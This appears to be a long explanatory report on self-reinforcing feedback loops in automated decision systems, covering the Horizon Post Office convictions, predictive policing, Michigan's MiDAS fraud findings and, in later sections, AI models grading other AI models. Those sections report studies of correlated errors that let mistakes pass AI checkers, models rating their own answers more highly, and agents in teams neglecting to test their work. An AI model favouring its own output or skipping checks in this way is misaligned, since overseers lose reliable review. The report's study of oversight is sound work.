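Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to a count cited by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The previous 11 years had seen only 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The rate had risen from about 8 a year to more than 50. Anyone counting could have seen the rise, but the Post Office could take it as proof that Horizon was catching thieves who used to get away with it. Somebody had to look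 for the missing money to tell whether Horizon was catching more thieves or reporting losses that had not happened.

### How the subpostmasters broke the circle

The decisive evidence came out in a civil case. The presumption mattered less there because the claimants had the money and the court orders to examine the system. Alan Bates and 554 other claimants sued the Post Office with funding from outside investors. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, had an independent expert study it, and called a former Fujitsu engineer who testified that staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions.

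Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that the Post Office spent over £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament). During the trial, the Post Office asked Fraser to step down. He refused, and another judge, Sir Peter Coulson, refused to let it appeal. People continued to argue about Coulson's ruling after the case ended. *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* (Rose, 2026) reports that Coulson wanted to answer a suggestion that he had backed Fraser because they were friends.

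In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It looked for cases in which Horizon's reliability had been essential and there was no independent evidence that money was missing from the branch. This approach resembles the tracing procedure above. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in a single Act in May 2024.

Some cases remain open. The benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) criticises the department's slow review of those cases. Fewer than 30 other cases involve Capture, a program that branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. Lord Beamish said that the Post Office first claimed to have no information about Capture, so campaigners pieced together the details from people who came forward.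 By June 2026 the Post Office was nevertheless opposing an appeal over a Capture conviction, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

### Where reform of the presumption stands

The presumption apparently still applies in late 2026. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it between January and April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, not evidence that a device merely records, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). That line could be hard to draw for systems such as Horizon, which recorded sales at the counter and also calculated what the till should hold.

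In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. In March she proposed a milder version, under which courts would admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. For all other computer evidence, the court would have to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments, the second after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, signalled that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. The bill became law in May 2026.

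Ministers had resisted earlier attempts, arguing that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a new burden of proof would cause delays. Baroness Kidron, who supported the amendments, answered that evidence so pervasive could hardly be left above the law (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Other countries offer some reassurance about delay. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, read out the minister's own comparison: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot said that these countries' criminal courts have not ground to a halt (debate on Parallel Parliament).

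Progress on the rules has been modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting evidence from computers. But the next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly in force since 5 October, does not amend the part of the rules where that item belonged. The committee may also lack the power to do more. At its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so new rules might make prosecutors disclose more about a computer but leave the presumption in place.

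Abolishing the presumption might not have saved Misra either. Section 69 required proof that the computer was working, and a Fujitsu engineer could have offered it. The subpostmasters needed access to the error log and somebody independent who could read it. In March, Kidron asked the minister how a person could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

### Patrols that create their own data

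The Horizon loop depended partly on people withholding records, but a police department can create a loop even when everyone acts in good faith. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, and if a program uses those discoveries to decide where they patrol next, its decisions shape its own data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use an urn of coloured balls to explain the consequences.

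In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in A and black balls for those in B. Each morning the program draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the program adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is the program's estimate of A's share of all crime.

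Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and the officer has a 50 percent chance of discovering a crime on any visit to either. Last year's records happen to contain three incidents from A and two from B. Eight days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of a visit to A | District visited | Crime discovered? | Red and black balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | Yes | 4 and 2 |
| 2 | 67% | A | No | 4 and 2 |
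| 3 | 67% | B | Yes | 4 and 3 |
| 4 | 57% | A | Yes | 5 and 3 |
| 5 | 63% | A | No | 5 and 3 |
| 6 | 63% | B | No | 5 and 3 |
| 7 | 63% | A | Yes | 6 and 3 |
| 8 | 67% | A | No | 6 and 3 |

The officer discovered a crime on half of the visits to each district. But A had six visits and B had two, so the records now contain twice as many crimes from A as from B, and the chance of a visit to A has risen from 60 to 67 percent.

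Another run could drift towards B. Over many runs, A's average share stays at 60 percent, but each run settles at its own share, which depends on the starting balls and on early luck. When the run starts with three balls for A and two for B, A's final share follows a Beta(3, 2) distribution. Only about 15 percent of runs end within five points of the correct share, 50 percent, and about 18 percent end with the officer going to A more than four days in five. Collecting data for longer doesn't help, because each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before.

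Unequal crime rates produce a worse result. If a visit to A has a 10 percent chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11 percent chance, B should get about 52 percent of the patrols. In the model, the program ends up sending nearly every patrol to B.

Counting crimes that residents report reduces the error, since people can call the police wherever officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, where the busier district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. When the model used only crimes that police discovered, it sent every patrol to that district. When reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives about 60 percent, which is much closer but still too high. The formula also assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the true rate.

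They correct this by discarding some of the discoveries. When the officer finds a crime, the program draws a second ball and adds a new ball for the crime only if the second ball is the other colour. At the start of the run above, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day becomes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 percent, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, also 12 percent. The extra visits to A no longer produce extra records, and over time the urn approaches the true ratio.

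The same filter also works on a commercial program without access to its inner workings. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other cities had used. Its estimates swung widely from run to run, but with filtered data they fluctuated around the right ratio.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they can't show how far any particular police force has gone wrong. The correction also accounts only for how often officers visit. If they search more people per visit in A than in B, the filtered data will still exaggerate crime in A. Detecting this requires data from outside the police, such as the public health data behind the Oakland estimates.

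### What a lender never learns

A police program collects too much evidence about some places, while a lender's program has none about the people it turns away, because someone who never received a loan cannot repay it or default. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. The "label" is the true outcome, and the system's own decisions determine which cases get one. Ensign and colleagues point out that employers see only how the people they hired perform, and that reoffending data cover only prisoners who were released.

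Suppose a lender uses a score to approve 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 570 of the 600, or 95 percent, repay. If only 100 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the score helps the lender identify who will repay. If 380 of them would have repaid, the rate among the refused is also 95 percent, and the lender would have done as well by choosing at random. The lender's records are the same in both cases, because they show repayment only by the applicants it approved.

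The missing evidence also pushes the lender toward refusing more applicants. Bad loans appear in the accounts as losses, but the accounts do not show which refused applicants would have repaid. A manager under pressure to reduce losses can raise the cut-off and see the repayment rate improve without learning how many good customers the company has turned away. If the lender retrains the program only on approved loans, the new version will also lack evidence about refused applicants.

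Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and their repayments would be independent evidence unless the other lender uses the same score. The lender could also approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, to see whether they repay. Neither check is easy to apply to decisions about releasing prisoners, because a person kept in prison has no way to show that release would have been safe.

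### Fraud findings in Michigan

Many agencies report results such as "fraud detected" or "cases closed". If the same program makes the findings and closes the cases, these numbers show how many decisions it made, but not how many were right.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that MiDAS had been wrong in 93 percent of those it decided by itself (Associated Press, 2017). Counting each finding as a detected fraud would have made the program look successful despite these errors. For 22 months MiDAS ran without human backup, and it also went through old cases from as far back as 2007. The agency has acknowledged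 about 20,000 false accusations from that period, Government Technology reported.

The state auditor had already found in February 2016 that only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). On its own, this would be weak evidence of the overall error rate, since people with good cases are more likely to appeal. But the later review didn't depend on who had appealed, and it found a similar error rate.

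The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give many of the accused proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time. The missing appeals made the loop harder to detect, because an uncontested finding looks just like a correct one in a table of closed cases.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 more fraud findings in which employees had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, a method that Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on.

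Averaging wages can make an honest claimant look like a fraudster. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other eight weeks and truthfully reports no wages. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which the agency spreads over all 13 weeks at $500 a week. She then appears to have hidden $500 in wages in each week of her claim.

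The agency employee who checks her case may redo the arithmetic and get the same answer. Only the employer's weekly pay records can show that she was telling the truth. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed averaging as proof of fraud, and the agency's reviewers reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. The lower error rate in this batch suggests that employees helped, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. But employees who work from the program's figures will repeat many of its mistakes.

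By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). But it kept using MiDAS. A later state audit covered 2.1 million fraud investigations from 2020 to 2022, and Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had closed 72.7 percent of them, partly because of rules in MiDAS. That figure indicates the size of the backlog, but someone would have to reopen a sample of the closed cases to learn how many the agency had decided correctly.

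### Human institutions mark their own work too

None of these loops needs a computer. A police sergeant with a paper map and last year's arrest book can send patrols back to the same streets, and the urn model would describe the result equally well. Bank managers never found out whether the people they refused loans would have repaid them. Supervisors judge caseworkers by files the caseworkers wrote themselves. Baroness Chakrabarti told the Lords that "no one should mark their own homework" in reference to the Crown Prosecution Service, whose lawyers were reviewing their own use of defendants' taste in music as evidence.

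People were also responsible for Horizon being judged by its own records. Fujitsu's staff had written down many of the errors, and the Post Office chose to prosecute anyway. A company with a paper ledger and the same attitude to its subpostmasters could also have jailed innocent people, though it probably would not have prosecuted as many as 900.

Most obviously, automation adds scale. A harsh fraud investigator might wrongly accuse a few hundred people in a career. MiDAS made about 20,000 false accusations in less than two years, and no employee had to sign any of them.

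Uniformity also removes the evidence that disagreement provides. If two caseworkers separately decide the same 100 claims and disagree on 15, the office knows that at least 15 of their 200 decisions are wrong, even without outside information about the claims. A fixed program gives the same result each time it processes the same claim, so its errors look like policy and running it again doesn't reveal them.

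When a program replaces staff, the hardest loss to measure is what they noticed by chance. The Dutch grants officers who phoned their students learned things that no form had asked about. A Michigan caseworker who lived near a claimant's factory might have remembered that it closed in February and wondered how the claimant could have been earning $500 a week in March. No manager planned for this knowledge or recorded it as a safeguard, so nobody counts its loss.

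A program's mistakes are usually easier to trace than a caseworker's bad habits because they tend to repeat. Once somebody identifies the cause, the agency can search for every case it affected, as Michigan could with averaged wages. But someone outside the loop has to get the records first, and the subpostmasters didn't get them until about twenty years after the first Horizon convictions.

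## When AI systems check other AI systems

Nevada's employment agency could have a second AI model check each ruling that the first one drafts. The second model could read every transcript in full, which employees may not have time to do. But if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the second model's check will provide little independent evidence that a ruling is correct.

Institutions have a practical reason to use AI to check AI, because software writes faster than people can read. In medical research, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes human review of thousands of test cases as untenable because of the cost and time. It cites a recent review which found that AI models increasingly grade other models' medical answers, and sometimes their own. Some officials expect government to do the same. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica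 reported comments that Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity chief at the Federal Transit Administration, made on a conference panel. He said that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, and predicted that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

### What a second check adds

Suppose a program decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 5 percent of them wrong, so 500 people receive a wrong decision. The agency adds a checker that also gets 5 percent of claims wrong. A mistake now gets through only if both systems fail on the same claim. If their errors are independent, the checker misses 5 percent of the 500 mistakes, which leaves 25 wrong decisions.

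The two systems may instead have correlated errors, meaning mistakes that they tend to make on the same cases. Both might misread a badly scanned doctor's note, for example, or have learned a rule that has since changed. Call the program's error rate p, the checker's error rate q, and the correlation between their errors ρ. A correlation of 0 means that a failure by one tells you nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. The share of cases in which both fail is

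pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term is the joint error rate if the errors were independent, and the second is the excess over that rate. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is this excess divided by the product of the two standard deviations. With both error rates at 5 percent, the square root is 0.0475, so a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.0025 + 0.0285, or 3.1 percent.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both systems fail | Wrong decisions the checker misses, out of 500 | Share of wrong decisions it catches | Claims on which the two disagree |
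|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 | 95% | 950 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 120 | 76% | 760 |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 210 | 58% | 580 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 310 | 38% | 380 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 0% | 0 |

A manager who looks only at how often the two systems agree will be misled. As the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.6, agreement rises from 90.5 to 96.2 percent, but missed errors increase twelvefold. Detecting this requires some claims whose right answers are known independently.

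A more accurate checker still helps. One that gets only 1 percent of claims wrong can miss at most 100 of the 500 errors, however strong the correlation.

### How alike the errors are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, directly measured ρ, the correlation between two models' errors, for nine models from seven developers. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The correlation averaged 0.39 and was highest, at 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies.

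To show what this does to a panel, Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated voters are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models barely helps, because the total can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Nine independent voters with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

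Some of this correlation comes from ambiguous sentences, where a "wrong" answer may only be a minority view. People make correlated errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten people are worth about four to six independent votes on these tests. But ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, since it was 0.44 on another test with clearer right answers.

Two studies from 2025 looked at many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. This figure is not ρ, because it ignores every question that either model got right. They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each chose a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed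 the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked people independently at random. A rejected applicant who tries another company may be ranked by the same model again, or by one that ranks people similarly.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier measure of agreement between models that adjusts for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 percent, they score 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. When both models have the same error rate, this score equals ρ. The paper refines the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that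 a model gives each answer.

They then compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Harder questions seemed to explain little of this pattern. So as models improve, a model checking another has fewer errors to catch but is more likely to share those that remain.

Those models are now old, but a study of newer ones had a similar result. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The models graded material such as student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, and the study compared 5,003 of their judgements with ones people had made. Despite their different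 design, the language models repeated the wrong verdict of one decision model, Jev, 96 percent of the time on its most confident errors, against about 50 percent if the errors had been independent. The vendors' more expensive models also repeated these errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried having a cheap model pass its uncertain cases to a better one, a common way of combining checkers. Even when they used the right answers to choose which cases to pass on, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest single grader. Some of the apparent shared errors may be due to the human raters, who may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the models. The same problem could arise in a benefits office whose caseworkers follow an unwritten practice.

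### When a model grades answers like its own

Correlated errors affect grading as well as decisions. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured each model's accuracy with a multiple-choice version of the same questions. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct, but on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. The average correlation across graders between the marks a model received and its similarity to the grader was 0.84. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. Barring a model from grading its own work is therefore not enough, since a similar model may mark it almost as generously.

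Ansari and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared each answer's rank from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the names made the effect slightly smaller, so it didn't depend on the models seeing their own names. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

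In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for many findings that models favor their own answers. A model that got a question wrong is a poor judge of answers to it, and may approve a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it. They therefore compared how a model judges its own answers with how it judges another model's. Only 51 percent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for about 90 percent of the total self-preference.

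The comparison by Ansari and colleagues doesn't fully rule out this explanation. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will rank its own answer highly for giving that dose. The wrong dose passes the check whether the model is repeating this error or simply favouring its own style, but the hospital's remedy may differ. Using a grader from another company should fix a bias towards the model's own style, but that grader may well have learned the same wrong dose.

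### Teams of agents

An institution can also divide a job among several agents. In a benefits office, one agent might read the documents, another calculate the payment and a third write the letter. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model.

In the main test, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, and the agents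 had to choose which one to give up.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who were each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A good result on one task, or from one agent working alone, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another task.

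The main cause in the sepsis test appears to be diffusion of responsibility, a tendency to leave problems to others, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer of the patients it missed, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the gap shrank by 84 percent. Something similar happened with people in Australia, where the policy team and the legal team each thought the other understood the payment software. However, diffusion of responsibility explained much less in the case of the news recommender.

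Adding reviewers, the most obvious remedy, didn't work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task and, for all but one model, close to it on the news task.

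The study covers only Claude models. Another Claude model classified the agents' actions from the transcripts, so part of the evidence for the explanation comes from the same family of systems. The evidence for the gap itself is stronger, because it comes from test patients with known diagnoses.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person. One of their four settings was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, a single Claude Opus 5 agent handling everyone succeeded in about 85 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for separate agents. In 80 percent of the cases where the urgent patient missed the deadline, some agent had all the relevant information by the end. Clear instructions, including one to make the booking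 before ending the call, raised the separate agents' overall success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent.

### A federal rule from draft to court

AI can now play a part in nearly every step of making a US agency regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency usually has to publish and explain a proposal, invite public comments, respond to the significant ones and justify the final rule. Anyone harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

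First, somebody has to decide which rule to make or repeal. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the many expected repeals had not appeared and that it was not known what had become of the plan. But Ascher (2026) writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that can pick out regulations for repeal and draft the documents. The law requires the agency to examine the relevant evidence and give its real reasons. The DOGE proposal allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated repeal, and Ascher and Lewis think a court could well call the resulting reasons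 "contrived".

The Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, has gone furthest in using AI to draft rules. In December 2025 more than 100 employees attended a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini, ProPublica reported. The presenter said it could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. When he entered a topic, it produced what looked like a proposed rule, although one employee recalled that the draft lacked the text of the regulation itself. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished, a staff member said. A senior technology official in the administration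 called the department's claims "a marketing thing", so the wider plan may be partly for show.

No court has settled how much of a draft a person must write or check. Ascher and Lewis reason from older cases about mathematical models, where judges required agencies to explain their assumptions and defend their methods. By that reasoning, the department would have to explain how it chose Gemini, what it asked for, how it checked the output and why it trusts the result. Judges have also insisted that responsibility for a policy stays with "the agency rather than the computer". The argument that an agency must do more than proofread a model's rule is reasonable but untested, according to Ascher (2026) in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*.

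A company, a campaign group or a private citizen could use a language model to write a public comment in a few seconds. No one knows how many do so, but the surges in claims and complaints that Schmitz, Hammond and Chan documented suggest that agencies should prepare for a surge in comments too. The Act requires an agency to consider significant comments, so the agency must consider a good argument about pipeline valves even if software helped to write it.

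Agencies were using AI to categorise comments before the current administration, and more are developing tools to do so. The Environmental Protection Agency has announced plans to sort comments with AI and says that people will supervise the whole process. A federal appeals court has warned that an agency may break the law if its decision-maker relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries, and Ascher and Lewis think the same could apply to a model's summaries. They note that under the DOGE proposal, people would spend 0.01 seconds reviewing each comment, which comes to less than 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

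A model could also draft the agency's replies. This is still more an ambition than a practice, though the DOGE proposal was a step in that direction because it would automate both the writing of rules and the analysis of comments. The agency has to consider objections before it answers them, and its officials must not have completely closed minds. Proving that an official's mind was completely closed is so hard that Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has done it. They suggest that AI could change this, because a model instructed to defend a proposal may be unable to concede a point.

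Suppose Gemini drafts a pipeline rule that doesn't account for a valve that can freeze. A retired engineer points this out in a comment. A second model, trained on much the same text, lists the comment in its summary as an objection to cost, and a third drafts a reply about cost. The official who signs the rule reads the summary and the reply, which match. Unless an employee opens the original comment, nobody in government may read it until a judge does in a court challenge to the rule.

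Even then, somebody has to sue, and they may not know AI was involved. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (July 2026), Newhouse reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Ascher urges people who comment on or challenge the department's rules to press it to disclose any use of AI.

### What AI checkers do well

AI checkers are still useful. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the checker caught 190 of the 500 wrong decisions. Employees reviewing a random 2 percent of the 10,000 claims would have found only about 10, even if they made no mistakes.

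AI checking is also cheap and fast. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Jev made its judgements across the nine sets of material in 29 seconds, for about six cents. The most expensive of the three language models in the main comparison took 16 minutes and cost about $20. A person who spent one minute on each of the 5,003 judgements would need 83 hours.

Consistency is a weaker argument for AI checkers than for programs with fixed rules, because chance affects a language model's answers. In an essay on first principles, Ascher recommends asking a model the same question more than once and having more confidence in the answer if the responses agree. This helps spot unstable answers, but Kohli's nine models were wrong in 9 percent of the cases where they all agreed, and nine answers from one model are even less independent.

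A correlated checker may be most useful for choosing which files people read. In the same example, the two systems disagree on 380 claims, and the first system is wrong about half of them. Employees who read those 380 files would find 190 errors, while 380 files chosen at random would contain about 19. The other 9,620 claims, where the systems agree, still contain 310 wrong decisions. If employees also checked a random 300 of these against the original documents, they should find about 10 errors and could estimate how many remain. These figures assume that employees catch every error in the files they read, which is less likely when they are tired or expect the machine to be right.

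### Conditions for delegating governance to AI

Legal scholars have begun to ask when AI should do this kind of work at all. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for answers in how US law controls government agencies. Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may not share its aims, and judges have to supervise those agencies without being experts. The law deals with this mostly by controlling what agencies may use their power for and what procedures they must follow.

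Applied to AI, this means that people should delegate a specific, limited task and state a clear principle to guide it. They should keep some decisions for themselves, or at least supervise them closely, such as where to set critical risk thresholds or how the military may use autonomous AI. The system should give reasons, consider the whole record, and take account of public comments. For example, an AI could research and propose when a company must run a full safety evaluation, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal.

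Caputo accepts delegation because Congress couldn't do the work of all its agencies, and people may not be able to govern advanced AI without AI's help. The weakest part of the comparison is the requirement to give reasons. Courts want an agency's true reasons, not a justification made up afterwards, but a model's written reasons, like those in Nevada's drafts, may not be the true ones. Caputo replies that researchers may learn to inspect models more closely than anyone can inspect an official's mind. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary.

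Ascher's essay is more restrictive, concluding that an agency should generate no more text than its people can properly check. It compares language models to junior staff whose work a manager must review. It also recommends that the amount of review depend on how much harm a mistake could do, and that reviewers see the prompts as well as the output. An agency should not use a model where checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily check a model's answer on whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but not on whether it is consistent with every relevant case.

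Sorting comments may fail this last test, because the surest way to check a summary of 50,000 comments is to read them. Ascher suggests testing the model on old rulemakings where staff have already analysed the comments, or checking whether its summary of new comments covers a sample of those that staff consider important. Both tests use independent evidence, which another model's approval would not provide.

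*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) is about scientific research by AI agents, but an agency could apply its advice to AI checkers. The paper recommends that the system that produces the work should not also evaluate it. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and each should record a judgement before seeing the others'. These precautions are sensible, but Törnberg offers them as proposals to test, and Kohli found that the three most strongly correlated pairs of models each combined models from different companies.

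An agency would do better to measure the correlation between the two systems' errors than to assume that systems from different vendors err independently. It could take 2,000 old claims at random, have experienced staff decide each one from the original documents, and run both systems on them. If each system is wrong on 5 percent of the claims, both should be wrong on about 5 of the same claims if their errors are independent, and on about 62 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

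## What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

An employee who reviews automated decisions usually sees the software's answer first, compares it with as much of the case as time allows, and then accepts or overrides it. Laws on automated decisions rely heavily on this review, and some let the affected person demand it.

When the only options are to grant or refuse a claim, human review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewers' overrides are right. Suppose a program decides 1,000 claims and gets 60 wrong, and reviewers override 50 of its decisions. If 40 of the overrides correct a mistake and 10 spoil a good decision, the number of wrong decisions falls from 60 to 30. If only 20 correct a mistake and 30 spoil a good decision, it rises to 70. The override rate is 5 percent in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show whether review reduced errors.

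### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many that help to decide on public benefits, jobs and loans. Article 14 obliges the companies that make these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

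- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Another article requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Even where it applies, two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

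Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and its only requirement on automation bias is that reviewers be aware of it. Awareness may achieve little. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a program that assesses benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that installs a hiring program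 in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore use it indefinitely without complying with Article 14.

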